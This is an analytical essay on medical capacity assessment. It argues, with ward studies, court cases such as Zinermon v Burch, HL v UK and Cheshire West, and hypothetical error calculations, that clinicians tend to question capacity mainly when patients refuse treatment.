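Observers can notice habits that assessors miss in themselves. For *Going home?* (Poole, Bond and colleagues, 2014), a researcher watched ward rounds and meetings on three wards in north-east England in 2008 and 2009. The team used medical notes and 92 interviews to compile case histories of 29 patients with dementia or cognitive impairment whose return home was in question. *Homeward bound or bound for a home?* (Emmett, Poole and colleagues, 2013) compares capacity assessments of such patients with the legal standards.

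Poole and colleagues report that the patient's answer mattered twice. If patients agreed with the ward team about where they should live, staff tended not to assess their capacity. If they disagreed, the staff were likely to conclude that they lacked it. Poole and colleagues offer this as an observation and not as a count. Their list of patients does show how closely the verdicts matched the destinations:

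| Team's verdict | Went home | Went into a care home | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has capacity | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Lacks capacity | 1 | 14 | 1 |

This table could have come from good assessors who let capable patients choose and arranged care for the rest, or from a team that first decided who needed a care home and then found incapacity in anyone who objected. The table doesn't show what each patient wanted at the time, which we would need to know to tell which happened, so the individual stories are more informative.

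Mr Collier (the names are invented) averaged 28 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, the highest score in the study. His home was squalid. He turned down carers and sheltered housing, usually by saying he would get round to it later. The team took his resistance as a lack of insight, judged that he lacked capacity and sent him to residential care, although he wanted to go home. At follow-up he said he felt tricked.

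Poole and colleagues conclude that worry about the outcome drove the verdict. They may be right, but the high score doesn't prove it. Kane's psychiatrists described patients with brain damage who could talk sensibly about risks but then failed to act on what they had said. A social worker believed that Mr Collier was putting up this kind of façade. The psychiatrists advised finding out how such patients manage in practice and putting the evidence to them. That would be just as useful with a patient who readily agrees to a care home, but it seems unlikely that anyone on these wards would have thought of it.

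An occupational therapist changed her view of Mrs MacVicar's capacity at about the time Mrs MacVicar became unhappy with the plan for her care. At first Mrs MacVicar said she was happy with the plan and didn't think she would manage at home, and the therapist thought she probably had capacity. Shortly before discharge, Mrs MacVicar believed she was going home and was unhappy about the plan, and the therapist became certain she lacked capacity. The therapist had other grounds, because Mrs MacVicar often didn't know where she was. But a formal assessment found that Mrs MacVicar had capacity, and it's hard to know how much weight the therapist would have given the confusion if her patient had stayed content.

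In Mrs Gardiner's notes, a consultant completed a form on whether she could decide to accept residential care. As evidence that she understood the relevant information, the consultant wrote that she admitted her memory was worse and was afraid to live alone. This shows that she shared the team's worries, but not that she knew what residential care would involve. She told a psychiatric nurse much the same, including that she couldn't imagine living alone and found her house too large. The nurse concluded that she lacked capacity because she couldn't retain information, so an agreeable answer didn't satisfy every assessor. Mrs Gardiner eventually went home, and the team considered her capacity borderline.

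A psychiatric liaison nurse on one ward wanted staff to assess every patient routinely. The nurse said that staff currently did it when they were about to make a decision the patient wouldn't like.

Swiss doctors described similar disputes to Poppe, Elger and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*. In two cases families or professionals could no longer provide the care a patient needed at home, and the doctors repeatedly told the patient that a nursing home was necessary, or persuaded the patient to go. This approach may be kinder than formally finding the patient incapable. But if the patient agrees, the disagreement that would have prompted an assessment disappears, and nobody learns whether the patient understood the argument or just got tired of it.

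### What clinicians think their colleagues believe

Some doctors may believe that they need to consider capacity only when a patient refuses. For the Veterans Health Administration's *Ten Myths About Decision-Making Capacity* (2002), researchers asked psychiatrists, geriatricians, psychologists and the chairs of hospital ethics committees to rate 23 possible pitfalls in assessing capacity. More than 900 replied. The final list contains the ten pitfalls that over half the respondents rated common and over 70% rated important. These include presuming that patients who go against medical advice lack capacity, and seeing no need to assess capacity unless a patient goes against medical advice.

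A journal version, *Ten myths about decision-making capacity* (2004), calls these common myths that clinicians hold. The survey doesn't quite support that wording, because respondents rated what they had come across and didn't have to say what they believed themselves. Many of the psychiatrists were also consultants to other wards. If ward doctors mostly call them about refusals, these psychiatrists will get the impression that their colleagues think only refusals matter, because they won't hear about a ward doctor who checks an agreeing patient's understanding and sees no need to call.

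The Veterans Health Administration recommends assessing patients whose illness puts them at risk of cognitive impairment, and any patient whose treatment is risky compared with its likely benefit. Both recommendations apply whether the patient accepts or refuses treatment, but the model questions are less neutral. To test appreciation, the doctor asks what is wrong with the patient's health, whether she needs treatment, what it will do for her, what will happen without it and why the doctor recommended it. A patient who has accepted the treatment can pass most of this test by repeating the doctor's opinion, while one who has refused is much more likely to give an answer that sounds like poor insight. Other questions on the list, such as how the patient decided to accept or reject the treatment, would help to correct for this, but only if the doctor asks them of patients who accept.

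Markson (1994), in *Physician Assessment of Patient Competence*, used a postal survey of 2,100 Massachusetts doctors to test whether they knew the legal standard and could apply it. The survey contained a patient scenario and general questions about the law. The Veterans Health Administration cites a Massachusetts survey, probably this one, in which fewer than a third of physicians thought that someone with dementia or psychosis could possibly be competent.

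Doctors who acted on that belief would question the capacity of every patient with dementia, including those who agree with what is proposed. The English ward staff did not do this, although they worked in a different country well over a decade later. Doctors' general opinions may be a poor guide to what they do with a particular patient. Kane and colleagues cite a 2015 survey by Hermann and colleagues that found such a discrepancy in doctors' attitudes to risk.

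### Changing only the answer

An experimenter can keep a patient's reasoning the same and change only whether the patient consents or refuses. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, give a reason to expect the same verdict in both cases. On many standard accounts, including theirs, a person who understands and appreciates what is relevant to consenting to a treatment also understands and appreciates what is relevant to refusing it.

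Several vignette studies resemble this design but keep the patient's answer constant. Takimoto's patient with anorexia refuses treatment in every version. *Health professionals' views on standards for decision-making capacity* (Volicer and Ganzini, 2003) reports 481 professionals' responses to a similar vignette, about a person with mild Alzheimer's disease who refuses treatment. Most respondents endorsed each of five basic elements of capacity as necessary, but only a minority endorsed all five. Both results can hold because if 80% endorsed each element independently, only $0.8^5$, or about 33%, would endorse them all. When professionals apply different standards, there is more room for the patient's answer to affect the judgment, but a study in which the patient always refuses can't test whether it does.

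Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, studied lay people's judgments of consent using stories in which the person always says yes. In their first experiment, 364 people recruited online each read one of nine short stories about someone consenting to surgery, sex or a police search. In the surgical story, a doctor offers Marvin an elective ankle operation. In one version he is able to weigh the pros and cons and does so, in another he is able to but doesn't bother, and in the third he is completely incapable of it. Participants rated statements on questions such as whether his "yes" counted as consent.

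The lay participants were less likely to accept a person's consent as valid when that person lacked the capacity to decide. They gave a capable person's thoughtless yes about as much weight as a careful one. So they distinguished the ability to decide from the quality of the decision, much as the law does.

But the experimenters *told* participants that Marvin was incapable. A doctor has to work it out from what Marvin says, and may have very little to go on if Marvin says yes at once. The result suggests that if people overlook incapacity in patients who agree, it is more because they fail to notice it than because they think it doesn't matter.

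A better test for clinicians would use two films of the same interview, identical until the last sentence, in which the patient either accepts or refuses. Each clinician would see only one film, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose and try to be consistent. The patient's reasons would have to fit both answers equally well, which a separate group could check beforehand. Otherwise a clinician could fairly say that the refusal didn't follow from the reasons. The patient's capacity should also be borderline, because the answer is unlikely to change anyone's mind about a patient who is plainly alert or plainly confused.

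The films would need to cover two kinds of treatment, to separate the effect of the patient's disagreement from the effect of how dangerous the choice is. Refusing a life-saving operation is more dangerous than accepting it, but accepting an ankle operation like Marvin's may be more dangerous than continuing with physiotherapy.

| Patient's answer | Doubt from an assessor who distrusts disagreement | Doubt from an assessor who goes by risk |
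|---|---|---|
| Accepts life-saving operation | Less | Less |
| Refuses life-saving operation | More | More |
| Accepts elective operation | Less | More |
| Refuses elective operation | More | Less |

The life-saving operation alone can't tell the two assessors apart, and most real disputes about refusal resemble it.

The experiment needn't be enormous. Suppose that 40% of clinicians find incapacity when the patient accepts and 55% when she refuses. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

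$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.55 - 0.40)^2} \approx 170$$

That is 340 clinicians for each kind of treatment. If the difference were 20 percentage points, about 95 per group would be enough, so Takimoto's 223 physicians would have sufficed for one treatment.

The effect could be larger on a real ward than in the film experiment, because the clinician may have an angry patient in front of them or a relative on the phone. It could also be smaller, because a ward doctor can go back the next day and ask again. The experiment would also miss patients whom nobody thinks to assess, since every participant is asked to judge capacity. To study those cases, the experimenter could show other clinicians the patient's conversation with her surgeon, without mentioning capacity, and ask what they would do next.

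## Court cases on agreement without capacity and on refusal mistaken for incapacity

Court judgments often record in detail what staff knew about a patient when he agreed or refused, and which legal protections he gained or lost as a result. But they can't isolate the effect of his answer the way an experiment could with two films that differ only in that answer.

### Signing in to a Florida hospital

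In December 1981 Darrell Burch was wandering along a Florida highway, bruised, bloodied and disoriented. Staff at a private mental health centre noted that he was hallucinating and believed he was in heaven. They asked him to sign forms consenting to admission and treatment, and he did. Three days later he signed more forms, and a sheriff took him to Florida State Hospital, where he signed again. A nursing assessment the next day recorded that he couldn't say why he was in hospital and still thought he was in heaven.

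On 23 December Burch signed a statement that he had read and fully understood the authorization for his treatment. Dr Zinermon, a staff physician, signed as the witness. Six days later Zinermon reported that Burch was still disoriented, delusional and psychotic.

Burch spent about five months in the hospital without a hearing, and later sued the staff. In *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), the US Supreme Court took these facts from his complaint and the attached records. It had to assume they were true because it was deciding only whether his claim could go ahead.

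If Burch had refused to sign, the hospital would have needed to use Florida's involuntary procedure to keep him for long. The hospital's administrator and two mental health professionals would have had to recommend it. Burch would have had a judicial hearing, a lawyer and an examination by an independent expert. If the court had found him incompetent to consent to treatment, it would have appointed someone to decide for him. After six months, the hospital would have had to release him or go back to court. He might have gone free, since a state can't confine a mentally ill person who is harmless and can live safely outside. As a voluntary patient, he had the right to ask to leave, but that right is a good safeguard only for someone who knows he is in a hospital.

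The hospital staff argued that Florida could not have foreseen individual employees breaking its rules, so Burch was owed only the chance to sue afterwards. Five of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Blackmun wrote for them that people with a mental illness may well be unable to consent, that staff may take their willingness at face value, and that the mistake happens at a predictable moment, when someone hands the patient the forms. Florida law allowed only competent people to sign themselves in but didn't direct anyone to check their competence. He added that a patient who is willing to sign but can't make the decision "certainly cannot be relied on to protest".

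Justice O'Connor, dissenting, pointed out that Burch had accused the staff of knowing he was incompetent or recklessly ignoring it. She argued that such staff would ignore one more rule as easily as they had ignored the existing ones. Her reading of the complaint is fair, but doctors in the ward surveys missed a great deal of incapacity without any sign of recklessness, and an instruction to check might well help doctors like them.

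The majority also suggested that a hospital might usually be justified in taking a request for ordinary medical treatment at face value, though not a request for psychiatric admission. That distinction looks doubtful given how much incapacity staff missed on the London medical wards.

The Court ruled only that Burch could sue. It didn't decide whether the staff had violated his rights or whether Florida's procedures were adequate, so it didn't require every hospital to test the capacity of people who sign themselves in. A later Florida statute requires the admitting physician to record, within 24 hours of a voluntary admission, that the patient is able to give informed consent. If the patient isn't able to, the hospital must discharge him or transfer him to involuntary status.

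### A compliant patient in England

HL, an autistic man in his late forties who could not speak, had lived with paid carers for three years after spending most of his life in Bournewood Hospital. In July 1997 he became agitated at a day centre, and a doctor sedated him. He went back into the hospital, where his psychiatrist decided that she didn't need to detain him under the Mental Health Act because he wasn't resisting. The European Court of Human Rights set out the next day's notes in *HL v United Kingdom* (2004). According to those notes, he was calm, had complied with all care and had accepted the change without problem. The notes also recorded that his carers were happy not to visit for a few days, but they did not see him again until November.

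If HL had fought the staff, they would probably have detained him formally. Detention would have required medical recommendations and a stated purpose, and it would have had time limits and given him the right to have a tribunal review whether he needed to be there. As an informal patient he had none of these protections. His lawyers could ask a court whether the hospital was acting lawfully, but that was a poor way to find out whether he needed to be in hospital.

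When the Court of Appeal indicated in October that it would rule in HL's favour, the hospital detained him formally. He then applied to a tribunal, independent psychiatrists reported that he did not need to be detained, and he was home by December. Formal detention led to the independent assessments that supported his release, even though it sounds worse for a patient than an informal stay.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in 1998 that the hospital had not detained HL during the informal part of his stay. The European Court disagreed. *Supreme Court and deprivation of liberty* (Brindle, 2015) explains that the European Court found that clinicians had complete and effective control over HL's care and movements, and that he was not free to leave. It also found that the judge-made rules the hospital had relied on did not amount to a legal procedure for depriving someone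 of liberty. HL's compliance didn't change the court's conclusion, because nobody disputed that he was unable to consent or object.

Parliament responded with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which came into force in 2009. When a person lacks capacity, a hospital or care home in England or Wales must get authorization before depriving them of liberty. Independent assessors check, among other things, whether the person lacks capacity and whether the arrangement is in their best interests. The person also gets a representative and can challenge the authorization in the Court of Protection. The procedure applies whether or not the person objects, so people who comply are assessed too. The survey by Owen and colleagues, which found that 39% of informal psychiatric patients in London lacked capacity, predates the safeguards.

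### Whether contentment removes the safeguards

The safeguards protect only people who are deprived of their liberty, so whom they cover depends on how that is defined. The UK Supreme Court's *P v Cheshire West and Chester Council and another* (2014) concerned three adults with learning disabilities, known as P, MIG and MEG, who lived in fairly homely placements. Lady Hale set out an "acid test" under which people are deprived of their liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and aren't free to leave. It didn't matter whether they had tried to leave, seemed happy or lived somewhere pleasant. All seven judges found that P was deprived of his liberty, but only four found the same for MIG and MEG.

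The argument for this rule was that people who can't complain about where they live most need someone from outside to look at it. Penny and Exworthy report in *A gilded cage is still a cage* that the Royal College of Psychiatrists then suggested assessing every informal psychiatric inpatient to see how closely staff supervised them and whether they would be allowed to leave. This would include patients who had never objected to anything, whereas capacity is usually questioned when someone refuses.

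It was also very expensive. According to Solicitors Journal's *AGNI and the end of the acid test* (2026), applications for authorization in England rose from 13,715 in 2013–14 to 137,540 the following year, and to around 300,000 a year by 2022–23. The backlog passed 120,000, and people waited far longer than the 21 days the rules allowed. An authorization that comes after a year or more does little to protect the person waiting for it. Assessors also spent as much effort on people who were content as on people who were fighting to leave.

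Northern Ireland's health minister wanted to revise the code of practice so that people who lack capacity to decide where they live could still consent to confinement through their wishes and feelings. On 2 June 2026, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that he could make this change, and overruled *Cheshire West*. The seven judges rejected the acid test from *Cheshire West* and told courts to consider the whole situation, including the type, duration, purpose and effects of the restrictions, how normal the placement is, and whether the person objects.

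"Valid consent" to confinement no longer requires capacity. A person can now give or withhold it if she is aware of her living arrangements, has a basic understanding of them and can show whether she is happy or unhappy with them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces passages containing some of the limits the judgment sets. Nobody should infer consent when there is serious doubt about a person's attitude. The judges also acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a disabled person is agreeing or objecting.

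*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) shows more clearly how little agreement may be enough. A care-home resident who understands her situation and has a realistic opportunity to object, but doesn't, can count as having consented tacitly. This arguably goes further than the minister's draft code, which required more than acquiescence. Compliance counts for less if staff are giving the person sedatives that could suppress objections. But the judges thought MEG had validly consented, although she took tranquillisers, had outbursts and sometimes had to be physically restrained. They were satisfied that the medication wasn't intended to stop her forming a view and didn't seem to have done so. They left P's case open.

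The judges had two replies to Lady Hale's concern about people who can't complain. They said that a wish to give people regular reviews was not a good reason to stretch the meaning of detention, and they thought it arbitrary to disregard the views of everyone who lacks capacity because some of them find it hard to express any. The second argument has force, because a woman who loves her care home may find repeated assessments intrusive. But she may also love it because she has forgotten that she could live elsewhere, or because staff tell her every day how lucky she is. Part of the assessors' job was to find out why she was content. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

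HL's case shows how this could go wrong, because a hospital could now offer the note that he had accepted the change without problem as evidence of valid consent. Under the acid test, that note was irrelevant. His sedation and the absence of his carers would count against the hospital, and a judge would probably find serious doubt about his consent. But a judge would consider the case only if someone brought it to court, as HL's carers had to.

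The new rule concerns confinement, not treatment, so a contented care-home resident may no longer get a visit from an outside assessor, who would have checked her capacity among other things. A resident who objects is more likely to get that visit, because an objection now usually suggests that she is being deprived of her liberty.

A person can also lose the safeguards without having agreed to anything. The Court of Protection case *AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* (2026) concerned a 25-year-old man with autism and severe learning disabilities who needed constant support. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports that he could express preferences, but that the evidence didn't show he understood his living arrangements well enough to consent to them. The judge still found no deprivation of liberty, because the restrictions were protective and AR's life was fairly normal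 for someone with his needs. The council offered to pay for an independent advocate for a year, and the judge did not order a review hearing.

### Refusals that led to court

*Lane v. Candura* (1978), by contrast, concerned a patient's refusal of treatment. Rosaria Candura was a 77-year-old widow in Massachusetts with gangrene in her foot and lower leg. She agreed to an amputation, then withdrew her consent on the morning of the operation. She later agreed and changed her mind once more. Her daughter asked a court for authority to consent on her behalf, and the first judge granted it.

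The Appeals Court reversed the decision. It observed that nobody had questioned Candura's competence until she withdrew her consent. Her thoughts sometimes wandered, her sense of time was distorted and she could be combative with doctors. Two psychiatrists disagreed about her competence. But she knew she would probably die without the operation. She had been unhappy since her husband's death, did not want to burden her children or live as an invalid, and did not expect the operation to cure her. The judges thought her choice might be irrational by medical standards but found her competent to make it.

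Candura's wandering thoughts could have given doctors a reason to check her understanding before they scheduled the amputation, but by the court's account, the question of her capacity came up only after she refused. Her case is better evidence of what prompted that question than of a hospital overlooking incapacity in a patient who agreed, because she was competent and her earlier consent was probably valid too.

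In *Re C* (1994) the patient's illness was much more severe. C, a 68-year-old patient at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had had a great international career in medicine. When his foot became gangrenous, a surgeon put his chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee at 15%. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one. More limited treatment removed the immediate danger, but the hospital would not rule out amputating later, so C asked the High Court for an injunction to prevent this.

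Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information about the treatment, whether he believed it, and whether he could weigh it to reach a choice. The judge concluded that C's schizophrenia had not been shown to prevent any of this and granted the injunction. His test is a forerunner of the one in the Mental Capacity Act, which does not list belief separately.

C wrongly believed he was an eminent doctor, which might have made it hard for him to take medical advice, so it was sensible to test his capacity. It would have been just as sensible if he had accepted the amputation, because the same delusion could have led him to accept. But he would then have had no reason to seek an injunction, and the hospital would have had little reason to go to court.

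In *CC v KK* (2012), KK, an 82-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and partial paralysis, wanted to leave her nursing home and return to her bungalow. The professionals, including an independent expert, agreed that she lacked capacity to decide where to live. Mr Justice Baker heard from KK herself and found that she had capacity.

He warned that professionals and judges may feel drawn towards whatever outcome protects a vulnerable person, and so fail to assess her capacity objectively. They may decide that she ought to care more about physical safety and less about the comfort of being at home, and then treat her different priorities as an inability to weigh the options. KK knew that she might fall and die at home. The council had also never told her in detail what care she could have there, so it was unfair to fault her for not weighing it up.

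The case is useful evidence because the professionals all agreed, and their kappa might have looked excellent if a researcher had asked them to rate KK independently. The judge's verdict isn't a perfect reference standard either, since someone who speaks lucidly in court may manage much less well at home.

A wish to protect people can also lead staff not to assess a patient who agrees. If KK had been willing to stay in the nursing home, the professionals would already have had the outcome they thought was safe, and on the wards that Poole and colleagues watched, staff might well not have assessed her. Baker, now a Lord Justice, has since also dealt with this opposite failure in his 2026 ruling on councils' assessments of care needs.

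### Why judgments can't give rates

Three cases in which a patient who refused turned out to have capacity don't show that most patients who refuse have it. Lawyers remember these cases because they set out principles, and judges in other cases have found that a patient who refused lacked capacity.

A larger collection of cases is more representative of what judges do, though not of patients. *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice* (Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues, 2021) analysed 131 published judgments from England and Wales that gave reasons for finding that someone had or lacked capacity. The researchers sorted the reasons into nine abilities: grasping information or concepts, imagining or thinking abstractly, remembering, appreciating, valuing or caring, thinking without acting on impulse, reasoning, giving coherent reasons, and expressing a stable preference. Their agreement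 on the sorting had a kappa of 0.63, so they sometimes disagreed about what kind of reason a judge had given.

Judges relied on appreciation when deciding both whether someone could understand information and whether she could use or weigh it. Appreciation is one of the abilities most easily confused with agreement, because a woman who says she doesn't need a care home may be unable to see her own frailty, or may see it and prefer the risk.

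The 131 judgments are good evidence of how judges justify their findings, but they can't show what first made someone doubt the person's capacity, because judges don't have to record that. The published reasons may also leave out some of what persuaded the judges.

Readers also cannot use these judgments to calculate how often patients agree without capacity, or how often professionals wrongly doubt a refusal. Going to court is slow and expensive, so people mostly do it when they disagree. Suppose that agreement without capacity is ten times as common as a disputed refusal, but only a hundredth as likely to reach a judge. Courts would then issue ten judgments about disputed refusals for every one about agreement without capacity, and a reader of law reports would wrongly conclude that disputed refusals were more common.

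Even the agreement cases reached court because somebody eventually objected. Burch recovered enough to complain, and HL had carers who wanted him back. A patient who doesn't recover and has nobody outside the hospital to ask about her is unlikely to appear in a law report.

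## What happens to errors when only refusals are checked

Court judgments can't show how often each kind of mistake happens. But with a few assumptions, we can work out how many mistakes a hospital would make if its doctors checked capacity only when a patient refused. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

### A thousand patients

In a hypothetical example, doctors recommend treatment to 1,000 patients. Nine hundred accept, of whom 225 (25%) lack capacity, and 100 refuse, of whom 50 lack capacity. The assessment correctly identifies 80% of patients who lack capacity (its sensitivity) and 80% of those who have it (its specificity). The 25% matches the rate among the chemotherapy patients in Nagoya, and the 80% sensitivity is much higher than ward staff achieved in most of the surveys.

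If the doctors assess only the refusers, they find 40 of the 50 who lack capacity, miss the other 10, and wrongly conclude that 10 capable refusers lack it. They also miss all 225 accepters who lack capacity, so in total they miss 235 of the 275 patients who lack it.

If clinicians assess everyone, they identify 220 people who lack capacity and miss 55. But they also wrongly label 145 capable people as incapable, 135 of whom had accepted treatment.

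The total number of mistakes falls only from 245 to 200. Whether that reduction is worthwhile depends on whether it is worse to treat someone who agreed without the capacity to consent or to take a decision away from someone who could make it. Of the 315 accepters who fail the assessment, 43% have capacity, so acting on a single failed interview would be rash.

Even a perfect assessment would find only 50 of the 275 incapable patients if doctors gave it only to refusers. The next table shows what happens when other assumptions change. "Wrongly labelled" means that the assessor judges someone who has capacity to lack it.

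| Assumption changed | Lack capacity | Found, refusers only | Found, everyone | Wrongly labelled, refusers only | Wrongly labelled, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 | 40 | 220 | 10 | 145 |
| 10% of accepters lack capacity | 140 | 40 | 112 | 10 | 172 |
| 200 patients refuse | 300 | 80 | 240 | 20 | 140 |
| Specificity is 96% | 275 | 40 | 220 | 2 | 29 |
| Sensitivity is 36%, specificity 96% | 275 | 18 | 99 | 2 | 29 |

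The last row is close to how the residents in Lausanne performed. They were poor at recognising incapacity, but if doctors like them judged every patient, they would still identify 99 people who lack capacity, compared with the 40 identified by a much more sensitive assessment of refusers alone.

Checking accepters does most harm when few of them lack capacity and the assessment often fails capable people. If $p$ is the share of accepters who lack capacity, checking them finds more incapable people than it wrongly labels only when

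$$p \times \text{sensitivity} > (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, $p$ has to be above 20%. If specificity rises to 96%, $p$ only has to be above about 5%. So the case for assessing everyone depends heavily on specificity, which gets less attention than the number of missed patients.

### Why accuracy among refusers is a poor guide

If a hospital assessed only refusers, its records would show a sensitivity of 80%, because its assessors recognised 40 of the 50 incapable patients they saw. However, they recognised only 15% of all the incapable patients in the hospital. The records would also understate specificity, which is 80% among the patients assessed but 99% across the hospital, where 715 of the 725 capable patients kept their decision.

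Checking capacity mainly when someone refuses leads to what statisticians call partial verification bias. This bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard mainly to people whom an earlier test has picked out, and leave everyone else out of the calculation. In capacity assessment, refusal serves as the earlier test. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that the bias makes estimates of sensitivity too high and estimates of specificity too low. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the X-ray test used as the reference standard.

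A hospital could correct much of this cheaply by assessing a random sample of the patients who accept. If it assessed 100 of them reliably, it could estimate the 25% figure to within about 8 or 9 percentage points.

We still can't assume that an assessment works equally well on both groups. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (2016) that most tests go wrong with people close to the cutoff. When a test moves from a group where a condition is common to one where it is rarer, more of the people with the condition tend to be mild cases, and more of those without it are clearly well. Sensitivity usually falls and specificity usually rises. In their invented example of a test for bacterial infection, sensitivity is 97% in a study comparing patients from a specialist clinic with people attending a different clinic,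 but 72% in the general population. Specificity also falls, from 97% to 92%, because the first study compared two sharply different groups.

In the thousand-patient example, half of the refusers and a quarter of the accepters lack capacity. If sensitivity among the accepters were 64% and specificity 92%, checking them would find 144 incapable people instead of 180, and would wrongly label 54 capable people as incapable instead of 135. The balance of correct to mistaken findings of incapacity would look better, but the assessor would miss more than a third of the incapable accepters while quoting a sensitivity of 80%.

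Refusers have usually had to explain their decision, often several times, while accepters may have said only "fine". The raters at the Maudsley also thought they had been lenient with patients who agreed. The lack of explanation and the leniency would both further lower sensitivity among accepters, regardless of how common incapacity is among them, and a study of refusers couldn't measure by how much.

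### Assessing a refuser again and again

Suppose a patient with capacity refuses an operation, and an assessor correctly finds that she has capacity. The surgical team is unhappy with this and asks for a second opinion, then a third, and stops only if somebody finds incapacity. If the three assessors judge independently, each with a specificity of 80%, her chance of losing the decision is

$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

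or about 49%. Of the 50 capable refusers in the example, 24 would lose the decision, instead of 10. An incapable patient who accepted the same operation would have had no assessment at all.

Real assessors are not independent. They see the same patient, read the same notes and may all be misled by the same odd remark, so they tend to misjudge the same people. This lowers the figure. If all three always reached the same verdict about a given patient, her chance would stay at 20%. The true figure is probably between 20% and 49%.

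Suppose that half of the capable refusers are clear cases, whom each assessor misjudges 5% of the time, and half are borderline, whom each misjudges 35% of the time. Average specificity is still 80%. If every capable refuser had the same 20% chance of being misjudged at each assessment, 49% would lose the right to decide after three assessments. With this mix, 43% lose it overall, but 73% of the borderline cases do.

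Pressure from the treating team could also raise the figure. In interviews with Kane and colleagues, liaison psychiatrists described teams that wanted a particular verdict, and someone called in for a third opinion can guess which one. If this pressure cut the specificity of the second and third assessments to 60%, the chance of losing the decision would be 71%, even if the assessors' mistakes were independent.

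Reassessment can be reasonable, since capacity can change within days. Appelbaum advises assessing patients twice when they seem to *lack* capacity, which protects them. Repeating the assessment only after a finding of capacity, without a new reason, is harmful.

Ireland's Mental Health Bill, as the government published it in July 2024, had a better rule for involuntary psychiatric patients. Kelly (2024), in *Ireland's Mental Health Bill 2024*, explains that when one assessment finds incapacity, a second professional who isn't involved in the patient's care must also assess the patient. If the second assessment finds capacity, the patient is treated as having capacity. If each assessment is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a capable patient's chance of losing the decision drops from 20% to 4%, but the chance of recognising an incapable patient also drops, from 80% to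 64%. Both figures would be higher if the two assessors tended to make the same mistakes. The rule doesn't help patients whose capacity nobody doubts, because the first assessment happens only if the psychiatrist thinks the patient may lack capacity.

### Whether patients would get the same treatment anyway

There is a good defence of checking only refusals. If a patient accepts the treatment her doctor recommends, finding that she lacks capacity means somebody else has to decide for her. That person will usually agree with the doctor, so she gets the same treatment, perhaps a day later. If she had refused, the finding could have changed what happened to her. Assessors have limited time, so they should spend it on refusals.

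Assessing the 900 accepters with the MacCAT-T, at 20 minutes per interview, would take 300 hours, or 100 minutes for each additional incapable patient found.

This defence is strongest for broken hips. Surgeons operated on 94% of 165,861 American Medicare patients admitted with a hip fracture and 97.8% of 64,102 patients in a British database (Bernstein, LeBrun and colleagues, 2017, *Presumed consent*). Delaying surgery is dangerous. In a meta-analysis of 16 studies, patients who didn't have surgery within 48 hours were 41% more likely to die within 30 days. Some probably waited because they were sicker, but an analysis designed to remove that effect still found 15% higher mortality.

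Yet Bernstein and colleagues still expect surgeons to establish whether the patient has capacity. They argue that surgeons may presume consent when the patient is incapable, the operation is urgent and there is consensus that it is right. They want doctors to examine the patient's mental state closely on arrival, treat any reversible confusion and search for relatives. If that fails, a small committee should choose the treatment, and surgeons should presume consent only when the 36 hours in which it is safe to wait are nearly over.

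The consensus is also weaker than the surgery rates suggest. In a study from Singapore, 727 of 2,756 patients with hip fractures (26%) opted against surgery, and in a Canadian study more than 10% had no operation. High rates elsewhere show how often surgeons operated, which may not reflect what patients would have chosen. If nobody checks whether patients who agree to surgery have understood the decision, their operations will count as evidence that everyone wants surgery.

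A Dutch study published this month shows how much the answer can depend on the patient. *Satisfaction regarding shared decision-making for operative and non-operative hip fracture treatment* (Oosterwijk, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2026) covers very frail patients aged 70 or over in 14 hospitals, where doctors discussed both surgery and comfort care with them or their relatives. Of the 80 patients covered by the interviews, 46 had dementia, and for 52 (65%) the decision was not to operate. Forty of those 52 had died by the time of the interview, four to six weeks later, compared with 3 of the 28 who had surgery. This doesn't mean surgery would have saved the 40, since the two groups differed and many families chose comfort over a longer life.

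The 65% shows that relatives who hear about both options don't always choose surgery. But the doctors had picked these patients because both options were reasonable, so the figure is weak evidence about hip fractures in general. It also can't show how many patients would have accepted an operation if a surgeon had simply recommended one.

The strength of the defence depends on how often a substitute decision-maker would turn down the treatment. If that share, $d$, is the same for incapable patients who accepted and those who refused, then in the original example checking the refusers changes the treatment of $40(1-d)$ incapable patients, and checking the accepters changes it for $180d$.

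If $d$ is 3%, roughly as for ordinary hip fractures in Britain, checking the 100 refusers changes treatment for about 39 people and checking the 900 accepters changes it for about 5. The defence is then strong. At 18%, the two checks change treatment for equally many people, although checking the accepters takes nine times as many interviews. At 65%, as in the Dutch study, checking the refusers changes treatment for 14 people and checking the accepters changes it for 117, so an interview with an accepter is almost as likely to change treatment as one with a refuser.

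But the assessment also wrongly labels 135 capable patients who accept treatment as lacking capacity. If substitutes decline treatment for 65% of them ($d$ = 65%), about 88 would lose treatment they had validly chosen. So the checks with the greatest potential benefit can also do the most harm, and it would make sense to require a second assessor to agree before anyone overrules a patient's consent.

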